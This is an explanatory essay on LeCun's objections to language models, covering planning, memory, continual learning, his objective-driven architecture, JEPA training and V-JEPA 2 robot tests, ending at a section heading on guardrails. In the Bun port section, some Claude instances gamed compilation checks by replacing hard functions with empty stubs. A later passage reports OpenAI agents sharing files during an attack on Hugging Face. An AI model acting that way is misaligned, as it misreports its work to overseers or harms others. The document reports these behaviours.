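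Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

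The same edits at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the word the researchers had inserted 70 per cent of the time, and it usually rewrote the whole line to fit it. After a line about moonlight, for example, it had written of a "peaceful night", but with "rabbit" inserted it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

A model that produces one token at a time can still prepare for words much further ahead. The network uses its activations at earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so next-token training rewards a calculation at a line break in a poem if it helps predict a rhyme seven words later.

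The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they presented are the successes. They also didn't show that Claude predicts how several possible lines would turn out and compares them. It had two candidate endings and worked backwards from one, which is planning in the everyday sense but far short of the search LeCun describes.

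Research from 2026 links this internal activity to harder problems. Anthropic's July study of the J-space found that blocking it took away Claude's multi-step reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on disguised Blocksworld. The model's successful solutions typically took 15,000 or 20,000 tokens, far more than on the ordinary version. The paper describes this length as crucial because it gives the model time to adapt its internal representations to the unfamiliar names. If that is right, the model uses part of the extra computation to learn what the actions do before choosing among them.

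### Porting Bun

Puzzles have exact rules and clear goals, so a long project is a better test of practical planning. A well-documented example from 2026 is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had persistent memory bugs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs.

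The work took 11 days in May. At its peak, about 64 instances of Claude ran at once, and the computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his estimate isn't independent. But the result is in use. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on Bun.

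Sumner made the main decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once, to keep the structure of the old code, and to clean it up later. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and they turned the results into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He then had Claude run a series of loops. In each one, an instance did a small task, such as translating a file or fixing the errors in one component. Two other instances, which hadn't seen the first one's reasoning, looked for faults in the result, and another corrected them. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests took much of the remaining time. Bun's existing tests, which make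 more than a million checks, were written in a different language from the program, so they worked on the new version unchanged.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, several instances ran commands that interfered with one another's files, so he banned those commands. Later, some got components to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. After he merged the code, his team found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests and reviews had missed.

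This task was unusually favourable. The old program defined the right answer, the compiler and tests showed where the new one was wrong, and any mistake could be undone. The agents seldom needed to predict the outcome of an action because they could try it. As in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a person supplied the strategy and software divided it into steps that a model could manage.

LeCun could fairly say that Sumner did most of the planning, but Sumner planned for dozens of agents at a time, with a few hours of preparation and less than two weeks of supervision. A model's weakness at planning limits an agent working alone much more than it limits a skilled person directing many agents.

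## How much does the lack of lasting memory limit language models?

While Claude was translating Bun, the network's parameters stayed the same. Whatever the agents worked out about Zig and Rust survived only in the written guide and the new code. LeCun considers this lack of memory a basic defect of language models. In March 2024 he said that they "don't really have persistent memory", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. In July 2025 he listed memory as one of four missing abilities, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

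LeCun doesn't always stress the lack of lasting memory. In his conversation with Manyika, he named three limitations of language models, and memory wasn't among them. But Manyika had asked about science in particular, so the omission may not mean much.

### Weights, context and files

A language model can draw on information from its parameters, its context window or outside storage such as files and databases. The parameters (or weights) hold what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The context window is the text the model can take as input at one time, including the user's messages, any documents and the model's own output so far. It normally starts empty in each new session. Outside storage can keep information indefinitely, but the model can use that information only when software copies it into the context window.

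The context window is a kind of memory. LeCun told Manyika that transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, are "stacks of associative memory modules". For each token, a module computes a query and compares it with a key for each earlier token. It then averages information from those tokens, with the closest matches counting most. This lets a model use an invented word or a new rule that appears only in its prompt, without changing its weights.

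LeCun objects that none of this works like a person's memory. The weights are permanent but don't change with new information, which the context window holds only temporarily. Saving that information to a file preserves it but doesn't make the network any better at its job. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* describes his objection as being that these systems lack long-term memory, work within a fixed window and don't learn from new experiences. At a World Economic Forum session while he was still at Meta, LeCun dismissed efforts to add memory and the other missing abilities to language models as an attempt to "bolt some warts on them".

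### Longer contexts

The simplest substitute for lasting memory is a bigger context window, and several companies now offer one of a million tokens. By LeCun's figures for reading speed, a person reads about 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so a million tokens is about six days' reading, which is less than a new employee takes in during the first two weeks.

Longer windows also need more computation. If the network compares each token with every earlier one, n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Engineers have found approximations that need less computation. Longer texts can reduce accuracy too, because each module divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens, and irrelevant passages can draw some of it away from the relevant one.

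*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways to keep a model learning. One of its tests gave agents chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. The researchers never reset the session, so the context kept growing and the whole history stayed in view. They used Qwen-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, after training it on successful runs by a stronger agent. The last column of the table assumes that every step in a chain is equally likely to succeed.

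| Steps in the chain | Whole chain completed | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 74% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 72% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 76% |

The researchers attribute the decline partly to the accumulating history, which pushes the information that later steps depend on further back. But a ten-step chain also gives the agent ten chances to fail, and the implied success rate per step doesn't fall as chains grow from three steps to ten. The comparison is rough because the chains differ from one length to the next, but these figures look more like the compounding of errors in LeCun's formula than like a memory that gets worse as it fills.

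The best evidence from 2026 that context handling matters for the strongest models is that GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own features for managing long histories.

### Retrieval

With retrieval, the full record stays outside the context window and software fetches what seems relevant. It usually splits documents into passages and computes a list of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then computes a list for the current question and copies the passages with the closest numbers into the window.

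Similarity search finds text that resembles the question, which isn't always the text that answers it. For example, someone investigating a crash may need a note about a change to a seemingly unrelated file. Dubach's *beyond vector search why llms need episodic memory* describes a design that splits the record into events and retrieves those close in time as well as similar passages, so the model can see what happened next. Dubach also repeats the company Mem0's claim that its memory product cuts token costs by 80 to 90 per cent while raising quality by 26 per cent, but says he can't validate it.

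Small failures add up when a task depends on many records. If a task needs ten records and a search has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

Retrieval also leaves the stored records unchanged. A hundred reports of late deliveries may together show that one supplier is unreliable, but no single report shows it, and a search that returns five of them could easily miss the pattern. Something has to read the reports together and write the conclusion down.

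### Notes and summaries

Agents can do that for themselves. With a method called ACE, the model maintains a written playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts, adding, keeping or dropping entries as it goes. In the Gmail test, a playbook raised the success rate of Qwen-32B, a larger model, on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, and it helped at every chain length.

Notes did worse when the task changed. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. One of their methods, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the best. It raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once GEPA moved on to biology. So a system that rewrites one set of notes for each new task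 can forget even if its weights never change. Separate notes for each task would avoid this, but the software would then have to pick the right set, which brings back the problems of retrieval.

The notes can also be useless. GEPA wrote instructions for predicting whether a company's share price would rise in the 30 days after its annual filing. The instructions were general advice on reading financial reports, and GEPA's accuracy fell on later years. An experienced analyst would have dropped rules that stopped working and judged each company against its own sector, but GEPA's instructions included neither step.

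When a model's context window is about to fill up, the model can write a shorter account of the work so far, and the software replaces the old text with it. But the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the rest of the task will require. If each summary preserved 90 per cent of the details that later turn out to matter, ten rounds would leave about 35 per cent. The loss needn't be that bad, judging by the context-shrinking system that Arbuzov and colleagues cite. An agent can also keep the originals in files and reread them. ACE makes small edits for a similar purpose, because a model that rewrites all its notes at once tends to make them shorter and vaguer each time.

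### Training a model after release

Some researchers think lasting memory requires changing the network, which none of these methods does. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Titans*, the host Nathan Labenz described a "missing middle" between knowledge in the weights and working memory in the context window. Titans, a 2025 design, adds a small memory network and adjusts that network's parameters as it reads, with larger adjustments for unexpected input. Nested learning, a related approach, combines parts that adapt quickly to recent experience with parts that change slowly and store what is worth keeping.

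In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, whose start-up Engram works on memory for language models, says that the bottleneck is now understanding new situations rather than raw intelligence. She wants to store that understanding in the models' weights, and she has a product to sell. She agrees with LeCun about the gap but expects to close it in the language models people already use.

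The main obstacle is that new learning overwrites old. The same parameters in a network contribute to many facts and skills, so an adjustment that teaches one can damage others. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

The Berkeley-led paper *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this with facts that had actually changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained Qwen3-8B on 500 changed facts at a time. They also tested the model on unchanged facts to see whether the training damaged its knowledge of them. They scored answers from 0 to 1.

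GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A training method called SDFT, which pulls the model towards its own earlier answers to protect old knowledge, did more harm, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers think the model blended old beliefs with new ones and corrupted facts that should not have changed. Reinforcement learning did better, raising the score on changed facts by up to 6.2 points out of 100 without lowering the score on unchanged facts.

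The methods ranked differently on other tasks. Only SDFT finished the three unrelated subjects with every score at or above its starting point. Reinforcement learning did badly on the share-price task because many outcomes there depend on luck, so it reinforced answers that were right by chance.

The team also tried test-time training, which adjusts some of the weights for each input as the model reads it. The version they used resets the weights before the next input, so nothing carries over. It averaged 46.9 per cent on the share-price task, slightly worse than a coin toss. It uses the weights as a second context window, and LeCun could fairly say that it doesn't provide lasting memory.

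Qwen3-8B is small, and the researchers ran it with its reasoning mode off, so larger models might forget less. The evidence for the largest ones is poor. *TFGN* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others lost roughly 15 to 32 per cent of their capability after training on four to six tasks in a row. The study also reports damage to particular components in the models' lower layers. Outsiders can't inspect those components in GPT-5.1 or Claude, so the study's figures deserve little weight until someone explains how the researchers got them.

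*TFGN* proposes a way to protect old knowledge during further training. It reports a forgetting score of −0.007, where zero means no loss, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on three bodies of text in turn, each a billion tokens long. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers, and absorbing more text is an easier test than learning a series of different tasks.

Companies update their models by training new versions. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5. Companies can therefore train new experience into the weights within months, but people choose which experience to include, and a user's agent doesn't learn from the mistake it made yesterday.

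### What an agent can do without lasting memory

In the July 2025 conversation, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic suggested that LeCun is optimistic partly because he believes language models will never become all-powerful. LeCun agreed, according to Digital Watch. The lack of lasting memory is one of the four gaps behind that belief, so it matters which dangers it would prevent.

The lack of lasting memory would hinder some dangerous plans. A system that has to reread its notes at the start of each session would struggle to know an organisation as well as someone who has worked there for years. It also depends on files that other people can find, read and delete, which makes a long secret campaign harder to sustain.

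In a single long task, an agent needs to remember only what has happened since the task began, and the context window and a few files can hold a lot of that. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours without any lasting memory of earlier tasks. Breaking into a computer network can take hours or days, and the damage is the same whether or not the agent remembers the break-in a month later.

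Many agents working together can also make up for each one's lack of lasting memory. The Claude instances that translated Bun shared one guide. When one agent writes down a useful discovery, all the others can read it almost at once, whereas people have to teach one another. METR found that OpenAI's agents shared messages and files on a common board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A person directing the agents also contributes their own memory.

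LeCun can reply that reading records isn't learning from experience, just as nobody becomes a surgeon by reading a surgeon's notes. The Berkeley-led researchers partly support him, concluding that methods which only change the prompt are insufficient in most of the conditions they tested. But the essay *Your LLM Has Amnesia* argues that human memory isn't so different from reading records, because the hippocampus, which handles memories of events, does something roughly like retrieval and passes summaries to the cortex. LeCun's own design also includes a separate short-term memory module.

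LeCun's reply is strongest for physical skills, which are hard to put into words. It is much weaker for computing, where a note recording which command worked on which server contains most of what an experienced person would remember. Memory add-ons may well fall short of human memory and still be enough for an agent to complete a damaging job.

Fixed weights also have a safety benefit that LeCun's argument leaves out. Users get the same network that testers examined before release. A model that kept learning could change after its tests, in ways that depend on whom it worked for. AMI Labs lists persistent memory among its aims, so its engineers would have to find another way to make sure test results still apply.

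## How would LeCun's objective-driven architecture work?

LeCun wants to replace language models with systems that predict the results of many possible plans, give each result a number called a cost, and carry out the plan with the lowest cost. He calls this objective-driven AI. The fullest description is a 2022 position paper he posted on OpenReview, a website where researchers publish and review papers. He wrote that other people had already proposed almost all the ideas in it, and that he was offering a way to fit them together. The paper contains no experiments.

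### The modules

The design has seven parts. To see what each one does, imagine a robot moving a full cup of coffee along a workbench to a tray, with an open laptop in the way.

The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world. This estimate is a long list of numbers that ideally records what matters for the task, such as the positions of the cup, the laptop and the tray, and leaves out the grain of the wood.

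The world model predicts the results of imagined actions. It also fills in what the sensors miss, such as the part of a tray hidden behind a kettle. LeCun proposes a single world model that the system adjusts for each task, so that knowledge gained in one task helps with others. Because all tasks share this model, the system can plan only one complicated task at a time.

The intrinsic cost scores how undesirable a state is. Engineers write it, and training never changes it. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, and "social" terms that make human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

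The critic predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns from the short-term memory, which stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. Suppose the robot's heat sensor registered a high cost ten seconds after its hand moved towards a hot pan. Training adjusts the critic to predict a high cost from the earlier state, so the next time the hand moves towards a hot pan, the critic predicts the cost before the sensor detects the heat. LeCun thinks machines built this way will inevitably have an equivalent of emotions, with the critic's predictions corresponding to fear or elation.

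The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost. The configurator prepares all the other modules for the task. It can direct perception towards the cup, point the critic at a subgoal such as "cup on tray", and change how much each cost term counts. LeCun calls the total cost of a state s its energy:

E(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

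The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which are fixed, and the TC terms belong to the trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the weights on the intrinsic costs can change. LeCun warns that complicated changes to these weights could make the system's basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control.

### One decision, from camera to motor

Call the current state s₀. The world model predicts each later state from the one before it and the next action:

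s_t = Pred(s_{t−1}, a_t)

The actor looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

[C(s₁) + G(s₁)] + [C(s₂) + G(s₂)] + … + [C(s_T) + G(s_T)]

Here C is the part of the energy that measures progress on the task, and G is the sum of the guardrail terms, which are high for states that engineers want the system to avoid regardless of the task.

Suppose the tray is a metre and a half away and the robot plans three actions ahead. C is one point for every half-metre between the cup and the tray. G is 10 points if the cup is above the laptop and zero otherwise. The actor compares two plans:

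| Plan | C after each action | G after each action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the laptop | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 13 |
| Around the laptop | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 |

The robot chooses the detour. Without the guardrail, the straight plan would score 3 and the detour 6, and the lower score wins, so any penalty above 3 reverses the choice. But G is computed only from predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that the cup will pass beside the laptop, the straight plan scores 3 and the robot takes it.

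The detour ends half a metre short of the tray because the plan covers only three actions. The critic can estimate the cost of what comes later, so the system doesn't have to simulate the whole task. The robot then carries out only the first action of the chosen plan. It looks at the bench again, estimates a new state and repeats the process, so if someone moves the laptop, the next plan accounts for it.

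A real actor would start with a rough sequence of actions and improve it, instead of receiving two finished plans. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means software can calculate how the total cost would change if each action changed slightly. The actor then adjusts all the actions in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats this until the cost stops falling. Small adjustments can't move a path from the left of the laptop to the right without the path passing over it, so the actor has to try such alternatives separately.

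Control engineers know this loop as model-predictive control. LeCun traces it to the 1950s, and his references include a 1978 paper on using it in industrial processes. In the classical version, engineers write down equations for how the system responds and a cost function to minimise. LeCun would have neural networks learn the model and much of the cost function, because nobody can write the equations for everyday environments such as a kitchen.

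Planning every movement would be slow, so LeCun adds a reactive mode, in which a separate network goes straight from the state to an action. The system trains this network to copy the actions that planning produced, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking. In this mode, the system chooses actions without using the world model or the cost, so guardrails affect those actions only through the earlier training.

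The system must also plan around things it can't predict, such as whether a car ahead will turn left or right at a fork. LeCun gives the predictor an extra input, called a latent variable, to represent what the system can't know. Changing its value changes the predicted future. The actor can pick the plan with the lowest average cost across these futures, or accept a slightly higher average to avoid a chance of something terrible. But two possibilities at each of 20 steps produce more than a million futures, and the system can examine only a few of them.

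LeCun proposes planning long tasks at several levels. Someone going to work plans to drive to the station and catch a train, without planning each movement of the steering wheel in advance. A higher-level world model would predict further ahead in less detail. The "actions" at that level would be conditions for the level below to meet, such as being at the station by eight, and the lower level would search for movements that meet them.

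### Training the world model

LeCun wrote that designing and training the world model is arguably the main obstacle to AI progress over the coming decades. He proposes JEPA for this, the architecture behind the V-JEPA video networks.

Let x be the part of a video that the network receives and y the part that it has to predict. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers s_x, usually called an embedding, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x, sometimes with the help of a latent variable z. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the distance between the estimate and the real embedding:

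loss = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The network can make this loss zero without learning anything. If the encoders output the same numbers for every video, the predictor only has to output those numbers too. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the embeddings vary in only a few of the available directions and so lose most of the information. Collapse is possible because a JEPA's target comes from an encoder that is itself being trained. A language model doesn't have this problem, because its target is the actual next token, which training can't change.

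One remedy is to show the network pairs that don't belong together and train it to keep their embeddings apart. LeCun argues against this because the number of pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the embedding. He prefers a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that makes collapse expensive. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, adds two such terms:

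loss = prediction error + λ Σ_j max(0, 1 − std_j) + μ Σ_{i≠j} cov_ij²

The network computes these over a batch of examples. The first sum penalises any component j of the embedding whose standard deviation is below 1. The second penalises pairs of components that rise and fall together. Suppose an embedding has two components. If every video gives (5, 5), both standard deviations are zero and the first sum is 2. If both components have a standard deviation of 1 but the second always equals the first, the first sum is zero and the second sum is 2, because each of the two covariances is 1.

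In practice, researchers combine VICReg with other safeguards by trial and error. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compared this process to Whac-A-Mole. They complained that degenerate embeddings can still satisfy some of the safeguards, and that others are slow or sensitive to their settings. Their replacement keeps the prediction error and adds a single regulariser, SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in every direction.

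Comparing clouds in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg picks random directions and projects the embeddings onto each one. Each example then has a single number per direction, and software can easily compare those numbers with a bell curve. If the embeddings have collapsed, the numbers pile up at one point, either in every direction or in the unused ones, and the penalty is high. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the isotropic Gaussian is the best shape for a broad range of later tasks when the tasks aren't known in advance. The method needs about 50 lines of code and has one setting to tune. The researchers tried it on more than 60 network designs, and a simple classifier using one network's embeddings named the object in 79 per cent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test.

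In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute how well the theory describes the trained networks. They found that SIGReg doesn't reach its Gaussian target in practice. They argue that it shouldn't, because the prediction error ties an embedding's length to its direction, while in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. With a relaxed target, they matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their criticism doesn't dispute that the method prevents collapse in practice, but it weakens guarantees that assume the embeddings form an isotropic Gaussian.

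One of those guarantees matters a good deal for LeCun's case. In May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) that, under strict conditions, the embeddings recover the real variables behind the images, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reported that planning with the embeddings would then give the same actions as planning with the true variables. The proof requires the variables to follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data to cover the possible states fairly evenly.

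The researchers checked this with a simulated two-joint robot arm. When the training images covered the joint angles evenly, the recovered angles matched the true ones with an R² of about 0.95. When the images came from an arm already pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. The taxi networks in the Manhattan experiments also learned poor maps when trained on efficient routes. LeCun's architecture still needs exploration, which is slow for a physical robot and can break things.

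### A robot that plans with V-JEPA 2

The best-documented test of the design on real machines comes from LeCun's former colleagues at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The network had to predict the embeddings of hidden patches. To prevent collapse, they produced the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocked training signals from passing through it, one of the older safeguards that LeJEPA was later designed to replace.

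Internet video doesn't record which action caused what. So the team froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm, together with the arm's recorded positions. The network takes the current embedding and a movement of the arm, and predicts the embedding of the frame a quarter of a second later. This is a world model in LeCun's sense. The training also follows his proposal that machines should learn mostly by watching, with only a little experience of acting.

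To give the robot a task, the researchers supplied a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a plan was the distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of that photograph:

cost = | Pred(a₁, …, a_T; current state) − Enc(goal image) |

For each decision, the software drew 800 candidate actions at random, kept the best ones, drew new candidates near them, and repeated this for ten rounds. The robot then carried out the first action and took a new picture. In one test, the action the software rated best pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the true distance, which does little harm when the robot takes a new picture after each move.

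The team ran the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a controller that imitates recorded demonstrations. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
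| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, since Octo had started from more than a million recorded robot runs. But Meta's researchers ran the comparison themselves, and each figure is based on 20 attempts. The robot also did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. Chance may explain part of that, but the robot also got more help in the longer task. The researchers gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished task, and the software switched from one to the next after a set number of steps.

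Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that predicts future images in full. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, which examined ten times as many candidates, so each of its predictions was about 150 times faster. Planning with Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing either object. These results support LeCun's argument for predicting embeddings when the purpose is control, although Cosmos might have done better if it had examined as many candidates.

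Even 16 seconds per action is slow, since a pick-and-place task with 18 actions took nearly five minutes of computing. In the comparison with Cosmos, the robot planned only one action ahead each time. The researchers explain that planning further is harder because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and the network's predictions become less accurate the longer it runs on its own output. LeCun criticizes language models for accumulating errors in the same way, so his alternative shares the problem. The robot limits these errors by observing the scene again after each action, as a software agent does by reading error messages.

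The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout the experiments. The robot's base was often out of the picture, so V-JEPA 2-AC had to infer which way was "forward".

In LeCun's terms, the system had perception, a world model and an actor, but no critic or configurator. Its cost measured only the distance to the goal photograph and included no guardrail terms. The researchers did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but only because the training data contained few larger movements, so predictions about them would have been unreliable.

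### Later models

Researchers have published many more world models of this kind since 2025. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes work that attributes JEPAs' ability to plan to the combination of predicting embeddings and including the action in the prediction. It also covers a version that represents several possible futures, as LeCun's latent variable would, but says researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to self-driving, cites recent studies that show some promise for planning at several levels.

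Progress beyond simulations is slower. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) presents LeWAM, which improved average performance on its simulated tasks by planning over candidate actions. Its developers name real-world data as the next step and say that planning is still slow and that someone has to supply the goal. Tech Times also reported that a benchmark from LeCun's research group, published within days of the May proof, showed that current world models are brittle.

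*Counterfactual World Models*, a preprint of 18 November 2026, identifies a question that no world model of this kind can answer from its training alone. Suppose a boat steers east and a hidden current pushes it south. Where would it have ended up if it had steered north in the same current? An ordinary world model predicts the average result of steering north over all the currents the boat might meet, and doesn't use the boat's drift to infer the actual current.

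The researchers prove that more data or a bigger network won't help. For example, a result might be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever of two actions a system takes. A case that gives 0.9 under the first action would also give 0.9 under the second in one world, but 0.1 in another. Since the system takes only one action in each case, its records look the same in both worlds.

Their solution assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The estimate for the untried action is then

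observed result + predicted result of the untried action − predicted result of the action taken

The world model predicts that the boat will move 10 metres in whichever direction it steers. If the boat steers east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south, the prediction missed 3 metres of southward movement, so the corrected estimate for steering north is 7 metres north. The correction needs no further training. Its error is small over short intervals because the two forces have little time to affect each other.

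On four simulated systems, the correction raised R² from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. The team also used their method to look for actions that, in hindsight, would have reached the goal. It succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 14 to 23 per cent for a planner that had a perfect simulator but did not know the outcome.

This would help a system learn from accidents. A robot that spills coffee because someone bumped the bench shouldn't learn to grip the cup differently, but LeCun's critic has no obvious way to tell whether the bump or the grip caused the spill. The method is less useful for choosing the next action, because the system doesn't yet know what disturbance it will meet. It also fails when a disturbance changes the strength of the action itself, as a worn motor does, and when sudden contact interrupts movement, as happens whenever a robot picks something up.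 The researchers tested the method only in simulation, using image encoders that others had already trained.

### What AMI Labs has shown

Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported in March 2026 that AMI Labs would build on JEPA and prioritize releasing open-source code. It quoted LeBrun, the chief executive, as saying that the company starts with fundamental research and isn't the kind of start-up that releases a product in three months. The News International reported the same month that LeCun hoped to build a "universal world model" but gave no date for the first one.

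By September, AMI still wasn't discussing product plans. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, told a conference that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. None of these reports describes a finished AMI model or gives test results for one.

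LeCun's 2026 papers don't show what the company has built. Klindt works at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Balestriero at Brown University. V-JEPA 2 belongs to Meta, although Rabbat helped lead it. The public evidence for LeCun's approach therefore comes from small experiments and from a robot arm at Meta, his previous employer. We can learn little from it about what the approach might achieve with a billion dollars.

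### What the design leaves open

In 2022, LeCun expected that making the design work would probably take many years. He didn't know whether a JEPA with several levels could learn from video, or which way of limiting the latent variable would work best. He called his account of the short-term memory somewhat fuzzy, and said the search for a good plan might be very hard when small changes to an action cause large changes in cost.

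LeCun called the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the architecture. It has to break a complicated task into subgoals and set up the other modules for each one, and he left open how it could learn to do that. Planning at several levels, which he described as a largely unsolved problem, depends on the same ability. Without multi-level planning, the system can plan only as far ahead as its detailed predictions remain accurate, which wasn't far for V-JEPA 2-AC.

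In the robot experiments, people did this work. They divided picking up and placing a cup into three stages, photographed each one, and set how long the robot should spend on it. The work was split in much the same way in the Bun translation, where Sumner chose the strategy and the agents carried out the steps. The published systems built on LeCun's design still need a person to plan more than a few seconds ahead, though he often cites planning as something that language models can't do.

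Language models are an obvious candidate for the missing part, since they can already turn a request into a list of steps. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting their world model to a language model so that people can state goals in words. If engineers went further and let the language model choose the subgoals, the planner would still score every action against its cost terms, but the kind of system that LeCun set out to replace would decide what to aim for.

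## Would hardwired guardrails keep such a system safe?

LeCun bases his safety claim on how his proposed system chooses actions. Its planner adds a guardrail cost, G, to the task cost, C, and carries out the plan with the lowest total, so the guardrails count in every decision it plans. In February 2026, Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal. In a reply reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun said that they need goals, and that engineers should design them so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals. He wrote that such a system must also obey its guardrails "by construction". He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but he blamed their lack of objectives, since they only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

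Six months earlier, LeCun had named the two guardrails he considers essential, submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. Hinton had told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should give AI systems "maternal instincts", because he expects such systems to try to gain more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he compared these to animal instincts. Evolution gave parents a drive to protect their young, and as a side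 effect many animals also protect helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

LeCun and Hinton agree less than this suggests. Hinton thinks that trying to keep smarter machines subservient won't work, and he wants them to care for people as a mother cares for a child. LeCun wants both submission and care, which can conflict, for example when an owner orders a robot to hurt someone. If the robot chose by adding up costs, its decision would depend on whether the penalty for disobeying or the penalty for causing harm was larger, and LeCun hasn't said which should be.

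### What holds by construction

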